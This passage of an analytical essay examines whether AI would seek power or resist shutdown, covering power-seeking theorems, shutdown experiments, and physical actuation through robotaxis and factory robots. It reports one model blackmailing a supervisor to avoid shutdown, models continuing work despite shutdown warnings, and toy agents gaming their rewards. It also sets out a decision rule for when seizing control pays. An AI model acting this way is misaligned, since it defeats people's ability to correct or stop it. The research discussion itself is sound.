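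Suppose the agent cares only about which outcome it ends up in, and that the four outcomes have four different rewards. There are 24 ways to assign those rewards. Outcome 1, which follows shutdown, gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, the agent does better by staying on. The agent doesn't need fear or ambition to prefer staying on in most of these cases, because staying on can lead to three outcomes and shutdown leads to only one.

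Turner and colleagues prove general results of this kind for *Markov decision processes*, a standard model in which an agent moves between states, collects a reward in each, and chooses actions that affect where it goes next. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^{*}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

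$R$ is a reward function, and $V_R^{*}$ is the most reward the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$. The discount rate $\gamma$ sets how much weight future rewards get. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, being switched off permanently has a power of 1/2. A state in which the agent can stay, or move to one neighbouring state and stay there, has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

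In the video game Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. So for most ways of assigning rewards, including ones unrelated to the usual score, the best policy avoids dying immediately.

The proofs rest on assumptions that no real AI satisfies. The model has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in and always chooses the best action. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they haven't proved it. The claim that matters most for premise 2, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, is only a conjecture. They also describe an environment in which gaining power would delay achieving most goals.

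"Most" also has a special meaning here. Turner and colleagues consider all the ways of shuffling rewards among states and count each one equally. But AI developers choose rewards deliberately, and if they could reliably make "off when asked" the best outcome, the number of other possible assignments wouldn't matter. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, but answer that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but their theorems don't show that such rewards are hard to find.

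### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

1. Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. Many are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

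Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for existential catastrophe needs the third claim, but Turner and colleagues' theorem is mostly about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

He also objects that the theorems leave out the designers, whose choices we would most like to know about. They model an AI wise enough to defeat humanity as a simple reward-seeker, although such models have long proved too simple for human thinking. They also concern agents with little moral understanding or motivation, whereas existing language models already reproduce many human moral judgments.

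*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) adds a problem with counting states. It replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same mathematics that made shutdown unattractive makes Dreamland attractive for most reward functions. In the tree above, dividing outcome 1 into ten ways of being off would make shutdown the best choice in 10 cases out of 13. Either the danger has an absurdly easy fix, or a sensible agent would treat all the Dreamland states as much the same, in which case we can learn little about what it will do by counting states.

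This seems to me a decisive objection to relying on the count, though not to Omohundro's original reasoning. A paperclip maximiser doesn't value Dreamland's states at random, because none of them contains any new paperclips. The same holds for an AI that cares about filled orders or cured patients. Companies want AI for many jobs that take time and change the outside world. An AI with one of these jobs as its goal would find it useful to stay on, whether or not the same is true for most conceivable goals.

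Thorstad's bank robbery example is harder to answer. Defenders can reply that he doesn't rob banks because he cares about other people, and that an AI with the wrong goal might not. But then the conclusion depends on what else the AI cares about and how much, which brings the argument back to premise 1. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power but don't obliterate every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. Countries also have competitors who can retaliate. Instrumental convergence explains why an AI indifferent to people would have a reason to harm them, but it provides no evidence that an AI will be indifferent.

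### A superintelligence with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out what she would probably do. If she has $n$ options, he counts an option as favoured when her chance of choosing it is greater than $1/n$.

Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, and give her more choices later. He therefore agrees with Bostrom about goal preservation, which Southan and colleagues reject. But he finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. In some situations, such as the decision tree, Sia may have to survive to have more choices later, but a bias towards having more choices isn't the same as a bias towards survival. He concludes that these biases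 give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Gallow also separates what it would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. If Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, then hoarding resources or inventing new technology would just keep you waiting. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the related difficulty that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. A lottery ticket raises your chance of being rich, but we can't infer that everyone who would like to be rich will buy one.

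The best reply to Gallow is that developers don't choose desires at random. Sia's milk run has a deadline, but if her job were to keep a town supplied with milk for ten years, spare lorries, a reserve of money and her own continued operation would all help. Gallow grants that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want some arbitrary thing, but he sets this aside for the sake of argument. Taking it into account makes Sia's goal less alien, which is reassuring, but also makes her more likely to have the kind of long-running goal for which survival and resources are useful.

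Gallow's point about costs still holds despite this reply. Some people have told him that a superintelligence could acquire resources at little cost. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't know that Sia's costs are low until we know what she wants. For an AI that strongly preferred not to take other people's property, taking goods even from an unguarded warehouse would have a high cost.

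### Asking it to stop

The theorems above concern an agent choosing whether to shut down, but in practice a person would usually ask it to. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether somebody presses its off button. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the consequences.

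Thorstad compares this with walking his dog, who would rather eat what it has just picked up but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down changes an AI's situation. It is evidence that a person has seen something going badly wrong, and an AI that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. Both are good points about an AI that cares about people, but a paperclip maximiser could use the request as advance warning.

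In a 2023 theorem about training, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that an AI is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the situations it trained on. They then construct a new situation in which most of those functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that learning doesn't work like this. Someone who has learned not to steal doesn't need a separate lesson about stealing albino snakes, and language models also apply general concepts to new cases. Thorstad admits that they do so imperfectly, but this is still far from giving every possibility equal odds.

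### What models did when told they would be shut down

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's Claude 4 was given fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The result shows that a model can connect its own shutdown with a means of preventing it. It is weaker evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere, because the experimenters had supplied both the shutdown plan and the affair.

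Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance so far. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

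At this stage, nobody had told the models that shutting down mattered more than finishing the problems. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the results came apart:

| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

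Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much about catastrophe from this. The models did no significant harm by continuing with the maths. The evidence comes from one study of one task. After the instruction to comply, the resistance came mostly from one of the thirteen models. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team clarified the strengthened instructions by telling three leading models how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared.

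The DeepMind team also told the models that they had to shut down because they were going to be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system. Resistance disappeared in that case too. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more, so the result is strong evidence that these models did not value theirs.

It is weaker evidence against Omohundro, whose robot doesn't value survival either. A model that avoids shutdown because it has maths problems to finish is doing roughly what he predicted. *Could we switch off a dangerous AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, treats similar behaviour by OpenAI's older o1 model as a fulfilled prediction and therefore as a reason to expect more of it. But a model that was unsure which of two instructions to follow would also have carried on with the maths. Of the two explanations, only confusion about the instructions predicts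 that a clearer instruction will solve the problem.

On the whole, the results suggest that GPT-5 and o3 resisted shutdown because they were confused. Confusion is a weaker explanation for Grok 4, which still resisted in 67 per cent of runs after an instruction that addressed the conflict directly. But it nearly always complied when told explicitly that shutdown took priority over everything else. That fits a model that gives too much weight to finishing its task, as GPT-6.1 Astra may have done, better than one that would defend a goal against its users. GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 all date from 2025, and more capable planners might resist shutdown more or less often.

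Some researchers are trying to remove the incentive to avoid shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained agents in simple grid worlds to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. The agents could collect coins and press a button to extend the run. They learned to collect coins efficiently however long the run lasted, but chose almost at random whether to extend it.

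An agent like that has no reason to fight for more time, but it gives up coins it could have collected by staying on. Thorstad points out that this loss grows without limit as the number of coins available in a longer run increases. He calls the loss a safety tax, and doubts that it is worth accepting until there is better evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown when it mattered.

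## How a route to physical action changes the stakes

When Grok 4 ignored an instruction to shut down, it went on to answer a few more maths problems. If software driving a lorry ignored the same instruction, it could kill someone. Premise 3, that an AI has or can get the means to act on the physical world, is about this difference.

An *actuation channel* is any route by which an AI's output changes the physical world. The route may run directly through a machine, such as a motor that turns when software sends it a number, or indirectly through networks, money or people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call much the same thing "access" and point out that identical models can carry different risks because of it. A model that can only read a factory's database can still mislead the manager who reads its reports. With permission to write to the database,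 the same model can also order steel. Indirect channels raise the separate question of whether an AI could gain access to a machine by persuading people or spending money, while the case is simpler if somebody has already connected the AI to one.

The kind of software using the channel also matters. A *narrow controller* is software that runs one kind of machine and makes no plans beyond that task. A thermostat is a very simple narrow controller, and the software in a driverless car can be a very complicated one. The car's software may predict what a cyclist will do and plan a path around her, but it makes no plans about the company that owns the car. A general planner can make such plans and use narrow controllers as tools. It doesn't need to be able to balance a forklift if it can send an order to software that can.

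*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes having a body from being able to reason. Many industrial robots have little ability to reason, and many AI agents have no bodies. Embodied AI combines the two, for instance in models that generate motor commands roughly as a language model generates words. A planner in a data centre that sends orders to a thousand simple machines also combines them, even though no single machine would seem intelligent.

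### Comparing channels

The table compares four cases on seven properties that affect how much harm can come through a channel. The entries describe typical cases. The robot plant is a hypothetical factory where general-purpose robots do the assembly, haulage and maintenance under one planner.

| | Chatbot | One factory arm | Driverless fleet | General-purpose robot plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | none directly | one | thousands | hundreds or thousands |
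| Force | none directly | can kill a person within reach | a tonne or more per car, at road speed | from a light grip to heavy lifting |
| Speed against human reaction | people can think before acting on a reply | often too fast to dodge | often too fast for a remote supervisor | too fast for anyone to check every action |
| Shared software | one model answers many people | often a program for that arm alone | the same release in every car | one planner for the whole site |
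| Range of tasks | wide, but people must carry them out | one or a few | driving | wide, perhaps including repairs and building more machines |
| Reversibility | good until someone acts on a reply | scrap is cheap, injuries may be permanent | crashes may be permanent | as for the arm, plus whatever the plant has already shipped |
| Ease of override | close the window | press the stop button | stop the cars remotely, perhaps in bad places | cut the power, if the site and its customers can manage without it |

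The fleet has far more force than the chatbot, but it can only drive. It can't change its own tyres, let alone mine ore or make a microchip. A general planner that took control of every car in a city could kill many people, but it would be no closer to running a steelworks. The robot plant may have less force than the fleet, but it would be more useful to a planner with an ambitious goal because it can do a wide range of tasks.

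Human supervision is less effective when a machine moves fast. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 21 metres in 1.5 seconds, so a remote supervisor who takes that long to react will often be too late. Stopping a chatbot mid-sentence is harmless, but stopping a machine can also create a new hazard, as when a car stops in a tunnel and blocks the road.

### The same mistake does more harm

If an image-recognition program fails to notice a person in a photo album, the result is a missing name tag, but the same mistake in a car may kill someone. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, says more generally that a perception model that is benign on its own can become hazardous once it is connected to actuators, the parts that move a machine. Physical dynamics can also make an error worse before anything corrects it. Because physical actions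 are usually irreversible, the survey treats recovery after a failure as a separate requirement from resistance to failure.

A route to physical action also makes wrong goals more harmful. Thorstad describes a simple agent that researchers rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head. If an agent did the same in a real greenhouse, the owner would lose the crop. Another agent, trained where trees were plentiful, learned to chop them down as fast as possible and went on to cause deforestation in new environments. These were toy systems, and Thorstad rightly says that no known example comes close to the degree of error that a catastrophe would require. But the damage from such an error depends partly on what the agent can reach, which can grow without any change in the agent.

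Perlo and colleagues describe a possible accident, similar to the paperclip story but on a small scale, in which a swarm of robots gets stuck in a jam and runs people over while trying to free itself. They also cite reports that industrial injuries rose after AI-controlled robots were introduced. The rise could have several causes, including a faster pace of work, so it isn't clear how much of it is due to the AI.

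A single robot arm can injure only the people near it, however bad its software is. If physical reach only made each mistake more harmful, it would be a reason for better industrial safety but would add little to an argument about extinction.

### Ten thousand cars

Suppose a company runs 10,000 driverless cars, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of a fault that makes it stop. On average, one car stops a day, whether or not the faults are independent.

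If the cars fail independently, none will stop on about 37 per cent of days. Ten or more will stop on the same day only about once in 25,000 years, so one recovery truck could probably keep up. The chance that every car stops on the same day is $10^{-40{,}000}$, which is effectively zero.

Suppose instead that all the cars run the same software, and the only fault is in that software. Each day, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the fault stops every car. The average is still one stopped car a day, but all 10,000 now stop together, about once every 27 years. One recovery truck is no use on that day. Ambulances can't get through, and the other companies' cars are stuck too.

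Both cases are extremes of a single formula. If $N$ is the number of cars that stop in a day, $n$ the size of the fleet, $p$ the chance that any one car stops, and $\rho$ the correlation between any two cars, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(N)=np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

The standard deviation is about one car with no correlation and about 100 with perfect correlation. A correlation of just 0.01 raises it to ten, so bad days can be much worse even if the fleet isn't perfectly uniform.

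The shared fault is also harder to find. A fleet with this fault has a 96 per cent chance of going a year without a single stopped car. Until the fault stops every car at once, that fleet's safety record would look much better than the record of the one with a breakdown most days.

Sharing software has advantages too. Engineers who find the fault can repair every car overnight, and they can try an update on a hundred cars before sending it to the rest. This trial catches faults that appear immediately, but not one triggered by a particular date or the first heavy snow.

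The same reasoning applies to goals. If training gives a model a wrong goal that shows only in some unfamiliar situation, every copy has that goal, and all the copies that meet that situation may misbehave together. Sienicki and Sienicki note that systems that share models, data or instructions may make correlated errors without anyone coordinating them.

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) imagines a chain of failures in an economy that depends heavily on automation. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack pushes a few automated systems into conditions unlike those they trained on, and they fail. Their failure worsens the shock, which pushes more systems into unfamiliar conditions, and frightened people add to the damage. Christiano finds it hard to see how people could withstand this without a large and perhaps very expensive effort to depend less on such machines.

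But in this example, people could still tow away the 10,000 stopped cars and drive themselves to work. A simultaneous failure would become an existential catastrophe only if people also couldn't recover from it, whether because they depend too much on the machines or because an AI is working against them.

### When seizing control pays

Being able to do more in the physical world could also change what a misaligned AI has reason to do. Bostrom concedes that agents with no easy way to acquire resources may often find that trying isn't worthwhile. By the same reasoning, trying may become worthwhile once an easy way appears, even though the agent's goal hasn't changed.

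Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, treats the decision as a comparison between what the AI expects from cooperating with people and what it expects from successful and failed aggression. The comparison can be put as a rule. Let $C$ be the value to the AI of cooperating, $G$ the value of a successful seizure of control, and $F$ the value of a failed one. If the AI thinks an attempt would succeed with probability $p$, seizing control pays when

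$$pG+(1-p)F>C$$

or, provided that $G$ is greater than $F$, when

$$p>\frac{C-F}{G-F}$$

The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real AI.

| Situation | C | F | G | Seizing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended goal | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Limited goal | 100 | 0 | 110 | 91% |
| Limited goal, but the AI expects people to replace it soon | 20 | 0 | 110 | 18% |
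| Open-ended goal, but people would keep the AI running after a failed attempt | 100 | 80 | 1,000 | 2% |

Suppose the AI in the first row has only a text window and thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of success, so it cooperates. Its operators then connect it to a large number of machines, its estimate rises to 15 per cent, and it decides to try. Its chance of success has only tripled, but the danger has risen from nothing to 15 per cent because the better odds also gave the AI a reason to try. Shulman emphasises the reassuring side of this, that an AI that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity is less dangerous than its chance of success suggests, because poor odds also reduce its reason to fight.

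An AI that behaves well while it has little reach may not do so once it has more. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and cooperates with people as long as that yields the most digits. If its situation changes so that destroying humanity would yield more, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Christiano similarly expects AI systems that seek influence to make themselves useful while people can still recover from a widespread failure of automation, and to stop once people can't. A commenter on his essay adds that any effective army would by then consist of robots, so people might be unable to fight back even if they were united.

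#### Open-ended and limited goals

An open-ended goal, like the paperclip maximiser's, is one that more resources always help to achieve. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI with such a goal would prefer to share the universe with as few rivals as possible. In the rule, this makes $G$ very large. If $G$ were a billion times $C$ and failure were worth nothing, a chance slightly better than one in a billion would be enough.

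This is a problem for the claim that physical reach changes incentives. An AI willing to act on a one-in-a-billion chance of success would probably try even without a robot fleet, so reach would matter most for less extreme goals. But the rule treats the decision as a single choice between acting now and never acting. An AI that expects much better odds next year would do better to wait, since a failed attempt now would rule out a later one. For a patient AI with an open-ended goal, more reach could determine when it acts rather than whether it acts.

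A limited goal makes $G$ only slightly larger than $C$, because cooperation already gives the AI nearly everything it wants. Shulman therefore suggests that, if robustly safe AI proves infeasible, developers could build systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy. He also suggests credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI would get from cooperation and from successful aggression. In the first row of the table, raising $C$ from 100 to 500 would raise the threshold from 10 to 50 per cent.

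A limited goal doesn't guarantee safety, however. In the third row, the AI wants no more than before, but it expects people to replace it before it has finished, so it has little to lose. According to *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an AI that doesn't care about people at all might not bother to keep them alive, even if it could fully achieve its goal without killing them. That is a fair point about an AI that has already won, but it is a weaker reason to expect an AI that could achieve its goal anyway to take a serious risk to win, because it would have almost nothing to gain.

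#### What the rule leaves out

Thorstad's objection depends on $G$ including everything the AI cares about. A successful seizure might bring an AI paperclips it values at 1,000 units. If it also values the loss of human control at −900, $G$ is only 100. That is no better than cooperating, so the AI has no reason to seize control even if it is certain to succeed. Thorstad names the two ways that concern about human control could fail to deter an AI. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI gives far too little weight to people losing control. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so highly that the goal outweighs even a substantial concern for people. A small misalignment, such as being slightly too enthusiastic about people drinking green tea, leads to neither.

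*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a more formal account of how reach and motive are connected. Tarsney considers agents that maximise expected utility and whose goals we know nothing about, and asks whether we can predict that they will choose the option with more power. Often we can't, because no general measure of power ranks every pair of options. Whether control of a port is more useful than control of a laboratory, for example, depends on what the agent wants. But an agent with absolute power could bring about whichever outcome it likes best, so no other option can be better for achieving its goals. Tarsney concludes that the prediction is more useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This supports the claim that incentives change with reach, but mostly at the extreme, and control of a fleet of cars is far from absolute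 power. Tarsney also says he is unsure how much weight the wider argument for catastrophe deserves.

The rule also treats $C$ as fixed, although people could offer a better deal. Since fighting harms both sides, there is often a deal that both would prefer. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein asks why humanity and an AI with broadly human abilities might fail to find one. The paper applies a bargaining model of war and argues that two standard causes of war are especially likely here. The first is poor information. It is hard to measure what an AI can do or to interpret how it works, so the two sides may disagree about $p$. The second is the difficulty of making credible promises. A generous offer does little to raise $C$ if the AI expects people to withdraw it next year.

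### Interlocks, emergency stops and a missing motive

The rule matters only if a general planner with the wrong goal gains control of the machines. Physical reach doesn't give an AI a wrong goal, and a narrow controller doesn't compare $C$ with $G$, because it can't plan to seize a factory.

Engineers also object that industry has spent decades learning to make powerful machines safe without trusting their software. An interlock can cut the power to a robot arm when someone opens the gate to its cage. An emergency stop lets anyone nearby do the same with a button. A separate safety controller, which is a small, simple computer, monitors the machine's speed and position and halts it at a fixed limit, whatever commands the main software sends. For robots that work alongside people, one technical specification sets out how much force and pressure a human body can take. Feng and colleagues insist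 that embodied AI still needs mechanical interlocks and limits on contact, and that newer methods add to these rather than replace them.

This is a strong objection because it doesn't depend on the AI's goal. When the gate opens, the arm loses power whether a paperclip maximiser or a well-behaved program is controlling it. A software update can't remove a steel block that stops the arm from swinging past a certain point. For a single machine doing a fixed job, good safeguards can keep the worst case small even if the AI's goal is terrible.

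Safety controllers are less effective against harm that comes from many permitted actions. A controller checks whether an arm is moving too fast, not whether the plant should be making the product. If a planner orders the wrong chemical, fills 50,000 bottles with it and ships them, every machine may stay within its force and speed limits. Feng and colleagues use the term "behavioral safety" for hazards that come from a system's own decisions when no component has failed, and they describe it as the newest and least codified part of the field. Perlo and colleagues find that existing rules for robots are poorly suited to highly autonomous systems that keep learning, because these features make it harder to test the systems and vouch for their safety.

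Several safeguards together may also be weaker than they look. Dung and Mai (2025) argue that how well layered protection works depends on how correlated the layers' failures are. Suppose a plant has three safeguards, each of which misses a dangerous action one time in 100. If they fail independently, all three miss it one time in a million. If they always fail together, for example because of a faulty update to shared software, all three miss it one time in 100. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping at least one safeguard off the network and free of shared software.

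Sienicki and Sienicki accept that switching off a known machine is often practical and effective, but they add that it works only if people notice the danger in time, can tell which components to stop, and can stop them without creating a worse hazard. A general planner might try to hide the danger, or to persuade a technician to bypass an interlock, in which case the safeguard depends on the technician's judgement. This argument assumes the planner can deceive the people around it, so it doesn't apply to an AI that is merely mistaken or careless.

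The remaining obstacle is dependence on the machines, which can arise without any deception. An organisation may have the legal authority and physical means to stop its machines but no other way of doing the work. A city that receives most of its food by driverless lorry could halt every lorry within a minute but would soon have to restart them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that independent fallback systems, staff who still have the necessary skills, and a rehearsed changeover all make stopping less disruptive. These measures cost money even when nothing goes wrong, so a company with reliable robots has a constant reason to cut them.

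## What AI controls in cars, factories and robots today

AI control of physical machines is most advanced in cars. Several thousand driverless taxis carry paying passengers on public roads, and software does all the steering and braking. Factories have about five million robots, but these usually repeat movements that an engineer programmed. General-purpose robots can work out how to carry out a spoken request, but they are few and often fail.

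### Driverless taxis and their safety record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has about 4,000 cars in more than ten American cities and gives over 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). The cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The largest Chinese service, Baidu's Apollo Go, had hundreds of cars in more than a dozen cities in April, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*.

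By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, less than 0.01 per cent of the three trillion miles Americans drive in a single year.

The cars are hard to compare with human drivers because American regulators require Waymo to report very minor contacts, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Waymo therefore counts only crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, raises the human injury figure to allow for unreported crashes, and adjusts for the streets its cars use. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which the insurance industry funds, instead read 736 crash reports from several companies for *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). They kept the 22 per cent that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

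| | Waymo's own analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | about 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Police-reportable crashes | – | 68% fewer than human drivers |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer | – |

The two injury figures are close, although the methods and periods differ. The 95 per cent figure is less certain because it is based on about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected from Waymo's benchmark. The advantage also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

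Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Other critics suspect that much of the benefit comes from automatic emergency braking, which human-driven cars can also have. These figures cover only Waymo. Companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and no other company volunteers it, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

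Even with these reservations, Waymo's cars probably injure fewer people per mile than average drivers do on similar streets. This supports the sceptics, since software has taken over a dangerous machine and made it safer. But crash rates leave out cars that stop in the road without hitting anything, and the two incidents most relevant to the argument about correlated failures would hardly show up in them. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can understate traffic jams and unusual cases, according to Infobae.

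### Two fleets that stopped

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan. Some were on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). One passenger pressed the car's emergency button several times, but the system ended the call each time. He rang customer service more than twenty times before anyone answered, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, 2026, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*).

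That report attributes the stoppage to a fault in Apollo Go's cloud system. Reuters (2026) reported the next day that police had spoken only of a "system failure". By late July neither Baidu nor the government had made the details public, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). A central fault would explain why so many cars stopped together, but outsiders can't check whether that was the cause or whether Baidu has fixed it.

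The authorities could still intervene. Baidu's Wuhan service shut down, and within weeks regulators stopped issuing new driverless permits across China. Companies could not add cars or enter new cities, though rival fleets kept carrying passengers. Regulators resumed issuing permits in some cities after a safety review ended in late June, and by 3 August people could again hail an Apollo Go car in three districts of Wuhan.

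Waymo had a similar problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across the city. Its cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they got through more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But a car sometimes asks a person to confirm its choice. The staff who answer, whom Waymo calls "fleet response", give advice but don't drive the car remotely, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo released a revealing postmortem on its San Francisco blackout meltdown*. So many cars asked at once during the blackout that requests backed up, and Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the delays added to the congestion.

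A small model shows why this can happen quite suddenly. Suppose a fleet has $n$ cars, each moving car asks for help once every $\tau$ minutes on average, and the staff answer $\mu$ requests a minute. A car that has asked stands still until it gets a reply. As long as $n/\tau$ is below $\mu$, the queue stays short. Above that point, the number of waiting cars $Q$ grows until the cars still moving ask only as fast as the staff can answer:

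$$\frac{n-Q}{\tau}=\mu \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q=n-\mu\tau$$

Suppose a fleet has 900 cars and its staff can answer 10 requests a minute (these numbers are invented, though Waymo had 800 to 1,000 cars in the city). If each car asks for help once every three hours, the staff get 5 requests a minute and can easily keep up. If a blackout makes each car ask after every half hour of driving, the queue settles at 600 cars, two-thirds of the fleet, and each of them waits an hour. Every car then added without more staff increases the number of stationary cars by one.

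In this model, each car behaves sensibly and none has a bug. They fail together because they face the same unusual situation and share a limited number of helpers. This is a problem for anyone who relies on human oversight as a backstop, because the oversight was weakest when most cars needed it. Waymo responded with a software update to let its cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", which raises $\tau$ in the model and means that the cars consult people less.

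Waymo used an override to order the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported. By then, at least three Waymo cars had got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The head of the city's emergency department complained that police and firefighters had to move the cars themselves and were becoming "default roadside assistance".

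The operator can stop a whole fleet, regulators can take it off the road, and a firefighter can move one car with some effort. A passenger may have very little control, as the man in Wuhan found. No published account of either incident involves a general planner. The driving software is a narrow controller, and the stoppage was not part of any larger plan it was carrying out. The damage stayed small largely because San Francisco could manage without its robotaxis that weekend.

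### A rule that went wrong

In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall notice to the American road-safety regulator, the car moved again because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over.

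Pulling over after a minor bump is a good rule, but the software applied it to a situation it had misclassified, and a manoeuvre meant to reduce danger made the injury worse. The machine was heavy enough to kill, and its behaviour is a small-scale example of a badly stated objective.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars by sending them new software. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test programme of a few million miles would probably not reveal a fault that rare, but a large fleet would soon encounter it. Waymo says its cars drive over 4 million miles a week, and at that rate such a fault would cause a crash once every two and a half weeks to six months.

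This case fits the sceptics' description of ordinary safety engineering almost exactly. Investigators found the error and engineers corrected it. Nothing in the cars blocked the correction, whereas a paperclip maximiser would try to prevent it.

### What a factory robot decides

The world's factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). Companies installed more than 600,000 robots that year, including 354,000 (59 per cent) in China and about 38,500 in the United States. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029.

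The federation's total doesn't separate preprogrammed machines from what Feng and colleagues count as embodied AI, in which a learned system makes the decisions. It therefore doesn't show how many machines are under AI control.

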